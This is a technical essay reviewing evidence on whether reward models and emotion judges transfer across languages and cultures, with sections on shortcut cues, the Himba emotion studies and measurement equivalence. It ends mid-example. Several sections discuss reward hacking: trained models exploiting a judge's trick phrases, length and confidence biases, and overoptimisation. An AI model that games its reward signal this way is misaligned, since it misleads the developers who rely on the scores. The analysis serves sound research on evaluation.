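Reward models are meant to improve other models, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether CARB or M-RewardBench better predicts how well they do this. They trained the same language model 17 times with reinforcement learning, using a different reward model each time, and tested the resulting models on tasks that require cultural knowledge. The reward models' accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in test performance (r² above 0.6), while their accuracy on M-RewardBench accounted for less than 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The contrast was similar when each of 20 reward models picked the best of 16 answers.

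This is good evidence that success on a translated benchmark is a poor predictor of performance on cultural tasks. However, the comparison favoured CARB, because the outcome tasks resembled it, and GPT-4o graded two of the three. M-RewardBench might be much better at predicting how a reward model affects coding or arithmetic in Arabic.

The team then edited answers to see what the judges were responding to. They made four kinds of edit to 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish questions about everyday knowledge. Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer says a clock makes an unlucky gift in China. A content edit could replace the clock with tea, which makes the answer wrong. The other three kinds of edit delete the words "in China", translate the answer into another language, or rephrase it, all without changing the claim.

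A judge of cultural accuracy should react strongly to the tea and weakly to everything else. Three of the ten judges did, and they had the highest CARB scores of those tested. The other seven had low construct sensitivity and low surface stability: their scores changed more when the wording, the language or the cultural label changed than when the content did. Surface features presumably accounted for a good part of some of these judges' CARB scores, since accuracy alone did not reveal the problem.

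Two details weaken the result somewhat. First, a lower score after a change of language is not clearly a mistake, because a person who asks a question in Arabic and receives the answer in Chinese has good reason to be dissatisfied. Second, for the graders, the team measured the probability the model assigned to the answer's text, not the verdict it would have given, and rewording a sentence can easily change its probability without changing anyone's opinion of it. The evidence is stronger for the five reward models, whose scores the team measured directly.

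### Emotion in the voice

Tone of voice can't be translated the way text can, so testing voice judges in another language requires new recordings and labels. Few large collections exist outside English. Su, Watanabe and Lee (2025), in *Enabling Internationalization of Affective Speech Technology using LLMs*, list five large collections of emotional speech: four in English and the Taiwanese one that Halmai and Gosztolya used. They warn that judges trained on such data may mistake a reserved voice for indifference, or the pitch patterns of a tonal language for arousal, but their paper is a survey and does not measure how often this happens.

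Halmai and Gosztolya measured a drop in performance against local labels, which were the average ratings of three to five annotators per Taiwanese clip. On the recordings used to develop the models, the English-trained judge's correlations with these labels were roughly 0.05 to 0.1 lower than those of a judge trained on about 100 hours of the Taiwanese recordings. This is a small loss for a judge that learned the task only from English ratings.

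But the judge trained in Taiwan was a weak baseline for everything except arousal. On the final test recordings, its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.61 for arousal, 0.37 for valence and 0.13 for dominance. A distress judge needs valence to tell panic from delight. If it measured arousal well and valence badly in both languages, it could lose very little accuracy in Taiwan and still be a poor judge of distress.

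A large drop can be just as misleading, as *VoxEmo* (2026) shows. The study trained an audio model, Qwen2-Audio, on each of four English datasets in turn and tested it on all four. CREMA-D consists of acted recordings, IEMOCAP of scripted and improvised dialogues, MELD of television scenes and MSP-Podcast of podcast clips. The scores are macro-F1 values multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones.

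| Trained on | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The last column shows that podcasts are hard for every judge, including the one trained on them, which scored 29.2. The judge trained on CREMA-D fell from 91.1 on its own dataset to 25.8 on podcasts, but that is only 3.4 points below the podcast-trained judge. The judge trained on television scenes scored 4.9 points above the podcast-trained judge. Scores in different columns are also not comparable, because each dataset has its own list of emotions. A drop on a new dataset is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a judge trained and tested on that dataset.

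To compare datasets more directly, researchers often keep only the emotions labeled in every dataset. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) does this in nine tests across languages, keeping happy, angry, sad and neutral. One of its sources, a German collection of acted speech, also has labels for fear, but the tests leave them out. Indonesian listeners had found fear very hard to hear in German voices, and a crisis line would almost certainly need to detect it.

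### Judges of spoken dialogue

Reward models for spoken dialogue rate a whole exchange, including what a voice assistant says and how it sounds. Developers have tested these models more on new kinds of recordings than on new languages, and how they made the test data usually determines the labels.

*SDiaReward* paired real conversations with synthetic speech of the same words and labelled the real recording as better. The larger version of its model matched 96.6 per cent of these labels, and between 90.9 and 98.3 per cent with some speech generators absent from its training. The smaller version was less robust, matching 99.4 per cent of the labels for YouTube conversations but 55.4 per cent for television scenes.

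When people judged a random sample of 20 pairs, they agreed with the labels only 76.7 per cent of the time. This small sample suggests that the model follows the rule "real speech is better" more faithfully than people do. It could have learned to recognise synthetic speech instead of naturalness. The researchers reply that a dedicated detector of synthetic speech got only 38.6 per cent right on one of the new generators, while their model got 95.3 per cent. This shows that the model does not depend on the same clues as that detector, but it may still depend on others that people don't notice or care about.

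In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave synthetic dialogues a 5 if both the content and the tone of the reply were right, a 3 if only the tone was wrong and a 1 if the content was wrong. Five experts then checked and adjusted the scores. The trained judge gave the correct score for 91.5 per cent of the test dialogues, but for only 80.8 per cent of 120 real conversations between people and voice assistants, some with distorted sound. A version that did not reason in writing before scoring fell much further, from 84.2 per cent on the content of synthetic dialogues, where the full model reached 90.8, to 59.1 per cent on the real conversations. Accuracy fell without a deliberate change of language, so a test in new languages would need to keep the recording conditions constant before anyone could attribute a drop to the language.

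### Ignorance or the wrong rule

A judge that does badly in Spanish may not know Spanish, or it may know Spanish well and have learned a rule from English that fails there. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They trained reward models on one set of instructions and tested them on another, in 69 combinations, including English to Spanish. For each they calculated what they call elicitation:

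elicitation = S / T

S is the judge's accuracy in Spanish after training in English, and T is the same base model's accuracy after training on Spanish examples. T estimates how well the base model could do the task if training taught it the right rule.

Suppose an English-trained judge gets 60 per cent of Spanish pairs right. If Spanish training raises this only to 63 per cent, elicitation (the ratio of the two scores) is 95 per cent, and the base model probably knows too little Spanish. If Spanish training raises it to 95 per cent, elicitation is 63 per cent. The base model could have done the task, but the English training failed to teach it a rule that works in Spanish. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, so the contrast is clearer when measured as gains over guessing. The English-trained judge achieves 77 per cent of the Spanish-trained judge's gain in the first case and 22 per cent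 in the second.

The method relies on Spanish training to bring out abilities the model already has without teaching it much. Clymer and colleagues therefore used at most 650 examples, but they acknowledge that even this may teach new skills. The Spanish examples may also contain clues to which answer is better, such as the better answer always being longer, which would inflate T. Where the researchers knew of such a clue, they measured T on a version of the data without it.

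Some of the failures described above may reflect knowledge that the judge had but did not use. On CARB, the small grader RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B rose from 54.6 to 75.5 per cent after Zhang, Chen and colleagues retrained it on data that included cultural preferences. Its original training had therefore drawn out about 59 per cent of the above-chance accuracy it could reach, although the retraining may also have taught it facts about the cultures. In Santali, Ghosal and colleagues raised one reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 44 to 68 per cent just by placing well-chosen examples from related, better-resourced languages before each question, so the model evidently understood more Santali than its first score reflected. The failure on valence in Taiwanese speech is closer to ignorance, because even 100 hours of local training produced a weak judge.

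High elicitation does not show that a judge learned the right rule. Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model only on Python programming problems, and it reached 87 per cent elicitation on questions about American history, which could suggest that it had learned what following an instruction means in general. But when they trained the same base model on ordinary instructions, it preferred disobedient answers to prompts that offered $100 for disobeying. Across all 69 combinations of training and test data, their reward models' verdicts matched the correct label 66 per cent of the time, and matched a cruder rule, picking whichever answer is more predictable as text to the base model, 70 per cent of the time.

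## Proxies that work in every language

Premise B is that a judge tracking a proxy would have failed in the new language. Results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the English-trained judge that did so well on M-RewardBench, cast doubt on this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested this judge and four other reward models for a bias towards confident answers. All five preferred wrong answers stated without hedging over wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the *correct* answer began with such a phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. These tests used English questions, so the bias may be weaker in Korean. But a judge can evidently do very well in new languages while its scores still depend partly on tone.

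### Length, formatting and tone

A proxy carries over to a new language most easily if a model can detect it without understanding that language. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures an answer's length by counting characters and its paragraphing by counting blank lines. Someone who knows no Thai could count both in a Thai answer. Chinese answers use fewer characters than English ones to say the same thing, but this matters little when a judge compares two Chinese answers, because both are shorter. The symbols that mark headings, lists and blocks of code are the same in every language.

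Some reward models favor long answers and others favor short ones, and either bias could carry over to new languages. For a set of school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues generated a concise correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one padded to 477 words on average. Padding shouldn't change how often a judge prefers the correct solution. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

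Some direct evidence suggests that length biases carry over between languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) built preference data in several languages using rewards calculated from a language model's own probabilities. Adding a length penalty improved the resulting models' length-controlled win rates in every language, but slightly lowered their uncontrolled win rates in every language except French. The longer answers may have been slightly better, or the grader may also have had a length bias.

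*Lost in Translation* tested judges of answers about images and measured how often they chose the longer answer when it was the worse one, averaged over 25 languages. On questions about charts, the judge Qwen3-VL-32B chose the longer, worse answer in 65 per cent of such cases, although it was wrong on only 33 per cent of all chart pairs. On a more general set of questions, the two figures were 39 and 31 per cent, so the bias towards longer answers depended heavily on the type of question.

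Judges may also rely more on superficial cues in languages they understand less well. In one example from the same study, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compared two descriptions of a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. In English, it rejected the description that mentioned a non-existent inscription on the bench. In French, it chose that description and praised its detail. The order of the answers also affected judgments more outside English in all three model families compared. For the InternVL-3.5 family, swapping the order changed accuracy by 16 percentage points in English and by an average of 31 in other languages. A tester can cancel the effect of order by showing every pair in both orders, but there is no equally simple remedy for length or detail.

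Confident tone and refusal phrases depend on words, so, like flattery, they work as proxies in a new language only if the base model represents them similarly in both languages. A judge trained on English safety data could learn to reward stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", whether or not the request was dangerous. A translator will normally replace one stock phrase with another, so this proxy should also work on translated responses. Safety was the easiest domain on CARB, the cultural benchmark. This could be because judges reward refusal phrases, or because safety questions have clearer answers.

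Native labels, unlike translated ones, could expose a bias towards confidence in a culture where people consider hedging polite or honest.

### Loudness, pitch and speaking rate

Loudness, pitch and speaking rate can also be measured without understanding the language. We can expect them to work across languages because fear and anger affect breathing and muscle tension, which tends to make speech louder, higher and faster.

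Voice proxies should still work less reliably across languages than the length of an answer. In van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's models, the weight on loudness varied considerably between cultures. Tonal languages use pitch to distinguish words, and normal speaking rates also differ between languages. A judge that relied on syllables per second might therefore give speakers of one language higher distress scores on average, even if it ranked the speakers within each language well.

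Premise B is therefore more plausible for voices than for text, but only if the test includes people who express distress in different ways. If actors made the recordings, they may have exaggerated the loudness in every language.

### How translation preserves a shortcut

Translating a benchmark also carries over any clue that reveals the better answer. Chen and colleagues looked for such clues by training deliberately crude predictors to guess which of two answers a public test set labels as better. One predictor used only the length of each answer, another used ten simple features such as the number of line breaks and the share of digits, and a third used short strings of characters. None of them had access to the question. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

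| Test set | Source of labels | Pairs | Surface predictors' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | how the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | how the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4 |
| RM-Bench | how the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7 |
| MT-Bench | human votes | 2,575 | 67.4 |

(The fifth set in the audit, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually, so the range of 55 to 67 per cent comes from these four.)

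Giving the predictors both answers matters because it let them compare the two. On RewardBench, no particular length marks an answer as good, but choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7 per cent of pairs.

Suppose that a team translates RewardBench into Korean, and that translation preserves which answer is shorter in 95 per cent of pairs. (This figure is an assumption.) The rule will be right in 59.7 per cent of those pairs. In the other 5 per cent, the shorter answer is now the one that used to be longer, which is the better answer 40.3 per cent of the time if reversals are equally common whichever answer is better. The rule's accuracy in Korean is then

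0.95 × 59.7 + 0.05 × 40.3 ≈ 58.7 per cent

The same calculation applies to every other language. Even if translation preserved the order in only 80 per cent of pairs, the rule would score 55.8 per cent. With nearly 3,000 pairs, guessing would rarely score above 52 per cent, so the rule would clearly beat chance in all 23 languages of a benchmark like M-RewardBench. Yet it does not measure the intended concept, and it would rate an empty answer above every other.

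### How much the shortcuts explain

The rule's success is a counterexample to premise B, but it is far too weak to explain the best judges' results. They score around 90 per cent on M-RewardBench, and the surface predictors reached only 62.4 per cent on the English original. Suppose a judge knows the right verdict for 75 per cent of pairs. If it guesses on the rest, it will score 87.5 per cent. If it instead uses surface features that are right 62.4 per cent of the time, it will score 90.6 per cent. The shortcut adds about three points. For a judge that knows only 20 per cent of the verdicts, the same shortcut adds about ten, so middling scores on translated tests deserve more suspicion than very high ones. (A large model could of course use subtler proxies than these predictors did.)

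Chen and colleagues' audit also provides evidence for transfer. The result for RM-Bench was close to chance because the benchmark includes the answers in every pair at three levels of style, so style did not reliably indicate the better answer. If a judge does well on a translation of RM-Bench, a preference for one style is a much less likely explanation.

The surface predictors also carried over poorly from one test set to another. Of the 20 ways to train a predictor on one of the five sets and test it on another, only two had labels similar enough to compare. In those two, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.16 and 0.11, well below what the predictors achieved within a set. Many of the shortcuts were therefore specific to one set. This strengthens the case for treating transfer as evidence, because shortcuts that a judge learned from one collection of English preferences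 may help it little on an unrelated benchmark in any language. But a translated benchmark keeps the peculiarities of the original, so it is a weaker test than one built independently in Korean.

Collecting human votes in each language would not necessarily solve the problem. MT-Bench's labels are human votes, and they were the easiest to predict from surface features. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this was a flaw in the test or whether people's preferences depend partly on length. If Korean voters also tend to choose longer answers, a judge that rewards length will match their votes, and both translated and native tests will support the wrong conclusion about what the judge measures.

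### Training searches for the judge's mistakes

Premise D is that a change of language resembles the changes the judge will meet in use. This is most doubtful when developers train another model against the judge's scores, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the judge overrates them. A new language also gives the judge different answers, but nobody has selected them for being overrated.

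Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick phrase that makes the judge score it above any honest answer. A benchmark of 3,000 pairs of answers would contain about six such answers, so the phrase could change the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the phrase is equally rare and equally effective in every language, forty translated benchmarks would reveal it no better. But a developer who generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the highest-scoring one will select an answer with the phrase 1.6 per cent of the time, and one who generates 1,000 will do so 63 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning could make the trained model use the phrase in nearly every answer.

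This problem predates reward models. Gehrmann describes early attempts to train translation and summarisation systems using metrics that counted the words a text shared with a reference text. Counting shared words works in almost any language, but the trained systems learned to produce disfluent text that scored highly. Metrics that compared meaning instead of words greatly reduced the problem.

### The overoptimisation curve

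In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured how this happens with reward models. They used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human annotators and trained other reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against one of these imperfect copies and scored the results with the gold model. The copy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The gold score initially grew with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's.

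Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

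The limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data gives surprisingly weak protection. If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the limit by less than 40 per cent. The mathematical model makes the severe assumption that comparisons reveal nothing about answers that were not in them, whereas real reward models do generalise. Even so, the general form of the law closely fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. A successful test in Korean adds no training comparisons, so it does not raise the limit, and the developer cannot tell from it when to stop.

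Developers can collect new human feedback on the trained model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round.

Optimising against a flawed judge doesn't always produce the familiar rise and fall in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews work showing that quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For example, a judge that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting the highest score does no harm. The harm depends on whether the judge's errors favour the answers that optimisation can find.

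The reward models that scored some languages more generously than others pose a related risk. If the model in training can choose its language, a bonus for Ukrainian answers will reward it for switching to Ukrainian.

### Removing one proxy can strengthen another

A developer who knows that a judge rewards length can subtract a penalty for long answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this while training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a Skywork reward model. The heaviest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour confidence anyway,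 so hedging less was an easy way for the model to shorten its answers.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved, more generally, that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a repair worked, shifted the bias to another feature, or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the test set and the reward model stay the same and only the starting point of the model being trained varies, yet the outcomes differ. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to examine the trained model's answers.

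The theorem is about repairs to reward models, but the same obstacle seems to apply to tests in new languages. A multilingual benchmark is also a fixed set of answers, written before a model is trained against the judge. Translating the benchmark into more languages does not add the answers that a model would learn during that training to exploit the judge.

### Judges that share mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that judging with several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it. A trick that fools one model may not fool the others, but models in a group often make the same errors.

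One reason may be that many judges share a base model. *SteerRM* (2026) identified internal features that respond to formatting symbols in one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, then intervened on the same features in five related reward models. All five improved on the hard part of the test, one of them by 28.4 per cent, but became less accurate on easy pairs. The reward models had apparently inherited the same way of representing formatting, although formatting affected their scores to different degrees.

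Judges with different base models can also make the same mistakes. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries in various languages were supported by their source articles. Two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of summaries, while human raters agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. All the prompted models matched the human labels between 70 and 74 per cent of the time. Two judges that each matched the labels 72 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes would agree on only about 60 per cent of summaries. To agree on 89 per cent, both must have disagreed with the human label on more than a fifth of them. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but Gehrmann's explanation that the two models rely on similar features is also plausible.

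This is a problem for multilingual tests that take their labels from another AI model. In *Lost in Translation*, GPT-5 labelled the chart questions, so a judge could score well by sharing GPT-5's biases. When the researchers checked 300 of these labels, at least two of three human annotators agreed with 93.5 per cent of them. This suggests that most of the labels are right, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias that optimisation could later exploit.

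### What transfer still removes

A defender of transfer can accept all this and still argue that a judge with fewer proxies is safer to train against. If a judge rewards particular English words, a model trained against it can learn to repeat them. A test in Korean would probably reveal this flaw before anyone used the judge for training.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this reply. It compares explicit reward models, the kind described earlier, with implicit ones, which calculate a score from how much training has changed the probability of the answer's exact words. Raising an implicit model's score for one answer may therefore not raise its score for another answer that means the same, and can even lower it. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from six language models. When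 they paraphrased or translated the test answers, the explicit models were usually more accurate. Translation revealed that the implicit models depended on particular words, and the researchers didn't have to guess which words to test.

But when Razin and colleagues tested the same reward models on mathematics and programming, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. So a developer who chose between them based on their results in translation could choose the wrong one for a new subject. This counts against premise D even when nobody trains a model against the judge.

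Moderate training against a transferred judge can work, as Wu and colleagues' human comparisons showed. But the overoptimisation curve rises before it falls, so we should expect such success from a reasonably good judge and limited training.

It is harder to say how much protection removing local proxies gives once training becomes more intense. If Lamparth and colleagues' result with the length penalty is typical, a model that can no longer raise its score with English words may learn to do so with length or confidence instead. Accuracy on M-RewardBench also barely predicted how well reward models trained other models for cultural tasks, so any benefit from good transfer was hard to detect. The risk depends heavily on how the developer uses the scores. If the trick phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, a developer who keeps the best of four answers will select one containing it only 0.4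 per cent of the time.

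## Whether success abroad shows the same concept

Premise C is that the local labels describe the same construct as the original ones. Psychologists have argued about a closely related claim since 2010, after an experiment with Himba people in northwestern Namibia. The listeners lived in remote villages with almost no exposure to Western culture, so they were unlikely to have learned from films how a frightened English speaker sounds. They still matched British laughs and screams to emotions more often than chance. Psychologists disagree about which concepts the listeners must have shared with the speakers to do this.

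### Matching sounds to stories

Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, took the result as evidence that people everywhere recognise the vocal signals of a few basic emotions. They first described the experiment in *Universal vocal signals of emotion* (2009). Each listener heard a short story in her own language, such as one about someone who suddenly faces a dangerous animal and feels very scared. An experimenter asked her how the person felt, to check that she had understood. She then heard two sounds, perhaps a scream and a sigh, and chose the one she thought the person in the story would make.

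The 29 Himba listeners did this four times for each of nine emotions. In two trials, the wrong sound had the same valence as the right one (both pleasant or both unpleasant), and in the other two it had the opposite valence. The Himba did better than chance for amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, but not for achievement, relief or sensual pleasure. A British group did better than chance for all nine.

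The published test statistics imply that the Himba chose correctly 83 per cent of the time for amusement, 74 for disgust, 73 for surprise, 70 for fear, 65 for sadness and 64 for anger. Guessing would give 50. A listener who could only tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones, but did so perfectly, would get both opposite-valence trials right and guess on the other two, averaging 75 per cent. Five of the six Himba scores are below that, so the scores alone don't show that the listeners heard anything more specific than valence. But such a listener should also have done well on relief and pleasure, if she heard those sounds as pleasant, and the Himba did not do well on either.

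### Naming sounds freely

In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) played American vocal sounds to 24 Himba and 24 people in the United States. They asked them to name the emotion in each sound, without the stories or the answer choices. Both groups recognised laughter, the Himba in 79 per cent of cases and the Americans in 69. The Himba also called some screams fearful, but they used "fear" for so many other sounds that their accuracy was no better than chance. For the remaining seven emotions, the Himba named the intended emotion less than 5 per cent of the time.

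The Himba did better on valence than on arousal. Their answers had the right valence for 50 per cent of the sounds and the right arousal for 37 per cent, compared with 75 and 73 per cent for the Americans. This is surprising because earlier studies had suggested that people mainly hear arousal in foreign voices. One possible reason is that the researchers had adjusted all the recordings to a similar peak loudness, which would have removed a strong cue to arousal.

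Naming a sound also requires more than recognising it. The Himba first described an action or situation, such as screaming, on 69 per cent of trials, compared with 12 per cent for the Americans. After prompting, the Himba named a mental state on 71 per cent of trials. About 71 per cent of these answers had the right valence, if all the other trials counted as mismatches. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, a study in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, warns that differences in language, schooling and social status may also have affected the comparison of free naming.

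Gendron and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 37 other Himba listeners, who again chose which of two sounds matched a story. This time the researchers systematically varied what the wrong sound had in common with the right one. The table uses an angry growl as the right sound and shows the per cent scores two imaginary listeners would get.

| Wrong sound | Shares with anger | Hears only valence | Hears only arousal | Himba result |
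|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | valence and arousal | 50 | 50 | no better than chance |
| Sadness | valence | 50 | 100 | no better than chance |
| Triumph | arousal | 100 | 50 | 60.9 |
| Relief | neither | 100 | 100 | no better than chance |

The Himba did better than chance only when the wrong sound matched the right one in arousal but differed in valence. Gendron and colleagues concluded that people can recognize valence across cultures but not specific emotions.

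The last row does not fit this conclusion. Anyone who can hear valence should be able to tell anger from relief, yet the Himba were at chance on such trials. The researchers suggest that the difference in arousal may have distracted them, or that the particular wrong sounds were harder. The 60.9 per cent result was statistically significant by the usual test, but would not have been after correcting for testing four conditions. Each listener heard only four or five trials of each kind, and no American group did the task. If the task was confusing, it could have hidden an ability to recognise specific emotions as well as an ability to hear valence.

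### Did the check teach the answer?

In 2015 Sauter's team replied with a reanalysis of their own data. Their Himba listeners had matched sounds to stories better than chance even when both sounds had the same valence, which hearing valence alone can't explain. Sauter's team also gave two reasons why the second team might have failed to repeat their result. The second team had included triumph, relief and pleasure, which the Himba had not recognised in the first experiment either, and had not made sure that listeners understood each story as intended.

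Gendron and two of her co-authors answered that they found the same pattern when they analysed only the negative emotions. On the second point, they argued that listeners in the first experiment may have learned a Western category from the procedure just before being tested on it. Listeners could not start the trials for a story until they had explained its emotion in their own words to the experimenter's satisfaction, and they then did all the trials for that emotion together.

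In *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task*, Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2018) tested whether the procedure could produce success by itself. They chose six emotions that have no one-word name in English, Mandarin or Hadzane, the language of the Hadza hunter-gatherers of Tanzania. One was *gigil*, a Filipino word for the urge to squeeze something very cute. They invented a sound for each emotion. Listeners who heard the sounds without a story did not agree on what the sounds meant.

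With the stories, the checks and the grouped trials, 55 Hadza listeners chose the invented sounds more often than chance overall, and their results were statistically significant for three of the six emotions individually. Chinese listeners succeeded on four and American listeners on all six. By the usual reasoning, gigil would look like a universal emotion with a universal sound, even though the sound had just been invented.

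This result doesn't prove that the check taught the Himba anything, because Hoemann and colleagues had no comparison group that did the task without it. They had also designed the sounds to suit their own understanding of each emotion, so listeners may have worked out which sound fitted better, as people can for many feelings they have no word for. Either way, success on this kind of task doesn't show that the listener already had the category.

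The same problem arises when a team collects local labels for a judge. Without guidance, some Korean annotators may misunderstand the scale. But if they study detailed guidelines translated from English, and the team drops those who fail a test on them, the remaining annotators may be applying the English concept to Korean voices. The team may want that, but then agreement with the annotators' labels is little evidence of how people in Seoul ordinarily understand distress.

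### The wrong options in a test

The Himba experiments also show that a test's result depends on its wrong options. Suppose a distress judge has to pick the more distressed of two Korean voices in 100 pairs. In 80 pairs the other speaker is calm and contented, and in 20 she is angry. A judge that responds only to valence will get the 80 right and guess on the rest, scoring about 90 per cent. A judge that responds only to loudness will also score about 90 per cent if the distressed and angry speakers are equally loud. If the other speaker were angry in every pair, the same judges would score about 50 per cent on the same distressed voices.

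A more informative test uses wrong options that differ from the right one only in the construct. Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013) ruled out valence as a cue in *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*. Actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States made sounds for nine positive and nine negative emotions. Swedish listeners judged the positive and negative sounds in separate experiments, so valence could not help them choose, but they still recognised basic emotions better than chance. This is good evidence that people can hear more than valence across cultures. It is weaker evidence about the Himba, because Swedes have far more contact with foreign voices. Arousal could also still have helped the listeners tell anger from sadness.

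What a text benchmark tests also depends on its wrong answers. If every worse answer in a helpfulness test is garbled, a judge that measures only fluency will pass in any language it can read. The wrong answers in CARB, the cultural benchmark, describe the customs of a different culture, so a judge would need more than fluency to reject them.

### Measurement equivalence

Even if a judge and its local labels concern the same construct, the same score may not mean the same amount of it in both languages. Psychologists test for this property, measurement equivalence, when they translate questionnaires. *Position* (2025), a paper on using human psychological tests on AI models, gives the formal definition that the psychometrician William Meredith proposed in 1993. In words close to his symbols:

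F(score | attribute, group) = F(score | attribute)

F is the probability distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know how distressed a caller is, also knowing whether she is Korean doesn't help us predict her score.

In practice, researchers usually work with a simpler model of each question, or item, on a questionnaire:

score = intercept + loading × attribute

The loading is how many points the score rises when the attribute rises by one unit. The intercept is the score of somebody whose attribute is at zero, which researchers often set at the average. Real scores also include some noise. Researchers test for three levels of equivalence, each stricter than the one before.

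The lowest level is the same structure, meaning that the same items belong together in both groups. Suppose an English questionnaire measures distress by asking listeners how much a caller trembles, weeps and pleads. In another culture, pleading might be ordinary politeness toward a stranger, and so belong with signs of courtesy instead. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a failure at this level means that the groups' constructs differ or that different items measure them, so the totals are not comparable.

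The next level requires equal loadings, which means that one more unit of distress raises the score by the same amount in English and Korean. Researchers can then compare how strongly distress is related to other things, such as the length of a call. But they still can't compare averages, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains, because all of one group's scores may be shifted up or down.

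The third level, equal intercepts, rules out such a shift. When intercepts differ, people with the same amount of the attribute get different scores depending on their group. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* checks for such differences between American veterans and other patients, so the problem is not limited to translation.

To test the levels, researchers fit a statistical model to both groups' answers, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and check how much the fit worsens each time. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and a drop of more than 0.01 is a warning. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports an index of 0.974 for the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire about how empathetic a technology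 seems. The index fell to 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts as well, so the scale passed at every level.

Many scales do not have equal intercepts across languages. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on several scales. Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered the fit index by at most 0.007, but forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it by 0.023 to 0.061. The researchers could therefore compare how the scales related to each other in the two samples, but had to treat differences in average scores with caution.

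Passing all three levels would still not show that a judge measures distress, since a loudness meter could pass them too.

### One cut-off for two languages

Suppose that a crisis line scores callers' distress from 1 to 7 and sends everyone with a score of 5 or more to a counsellor at once. For English callers, the judge's score equals the caller's true distress. For Korean callers, the loading is the same but the intercept is one point lower:

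English score = 0 + 1 × distress

Korean score = −1 + 1 × distress

Out of every 100 callers in each language, suppose that distress is distributed as follows.

| True distress | Callers per 100 | English score | Korean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

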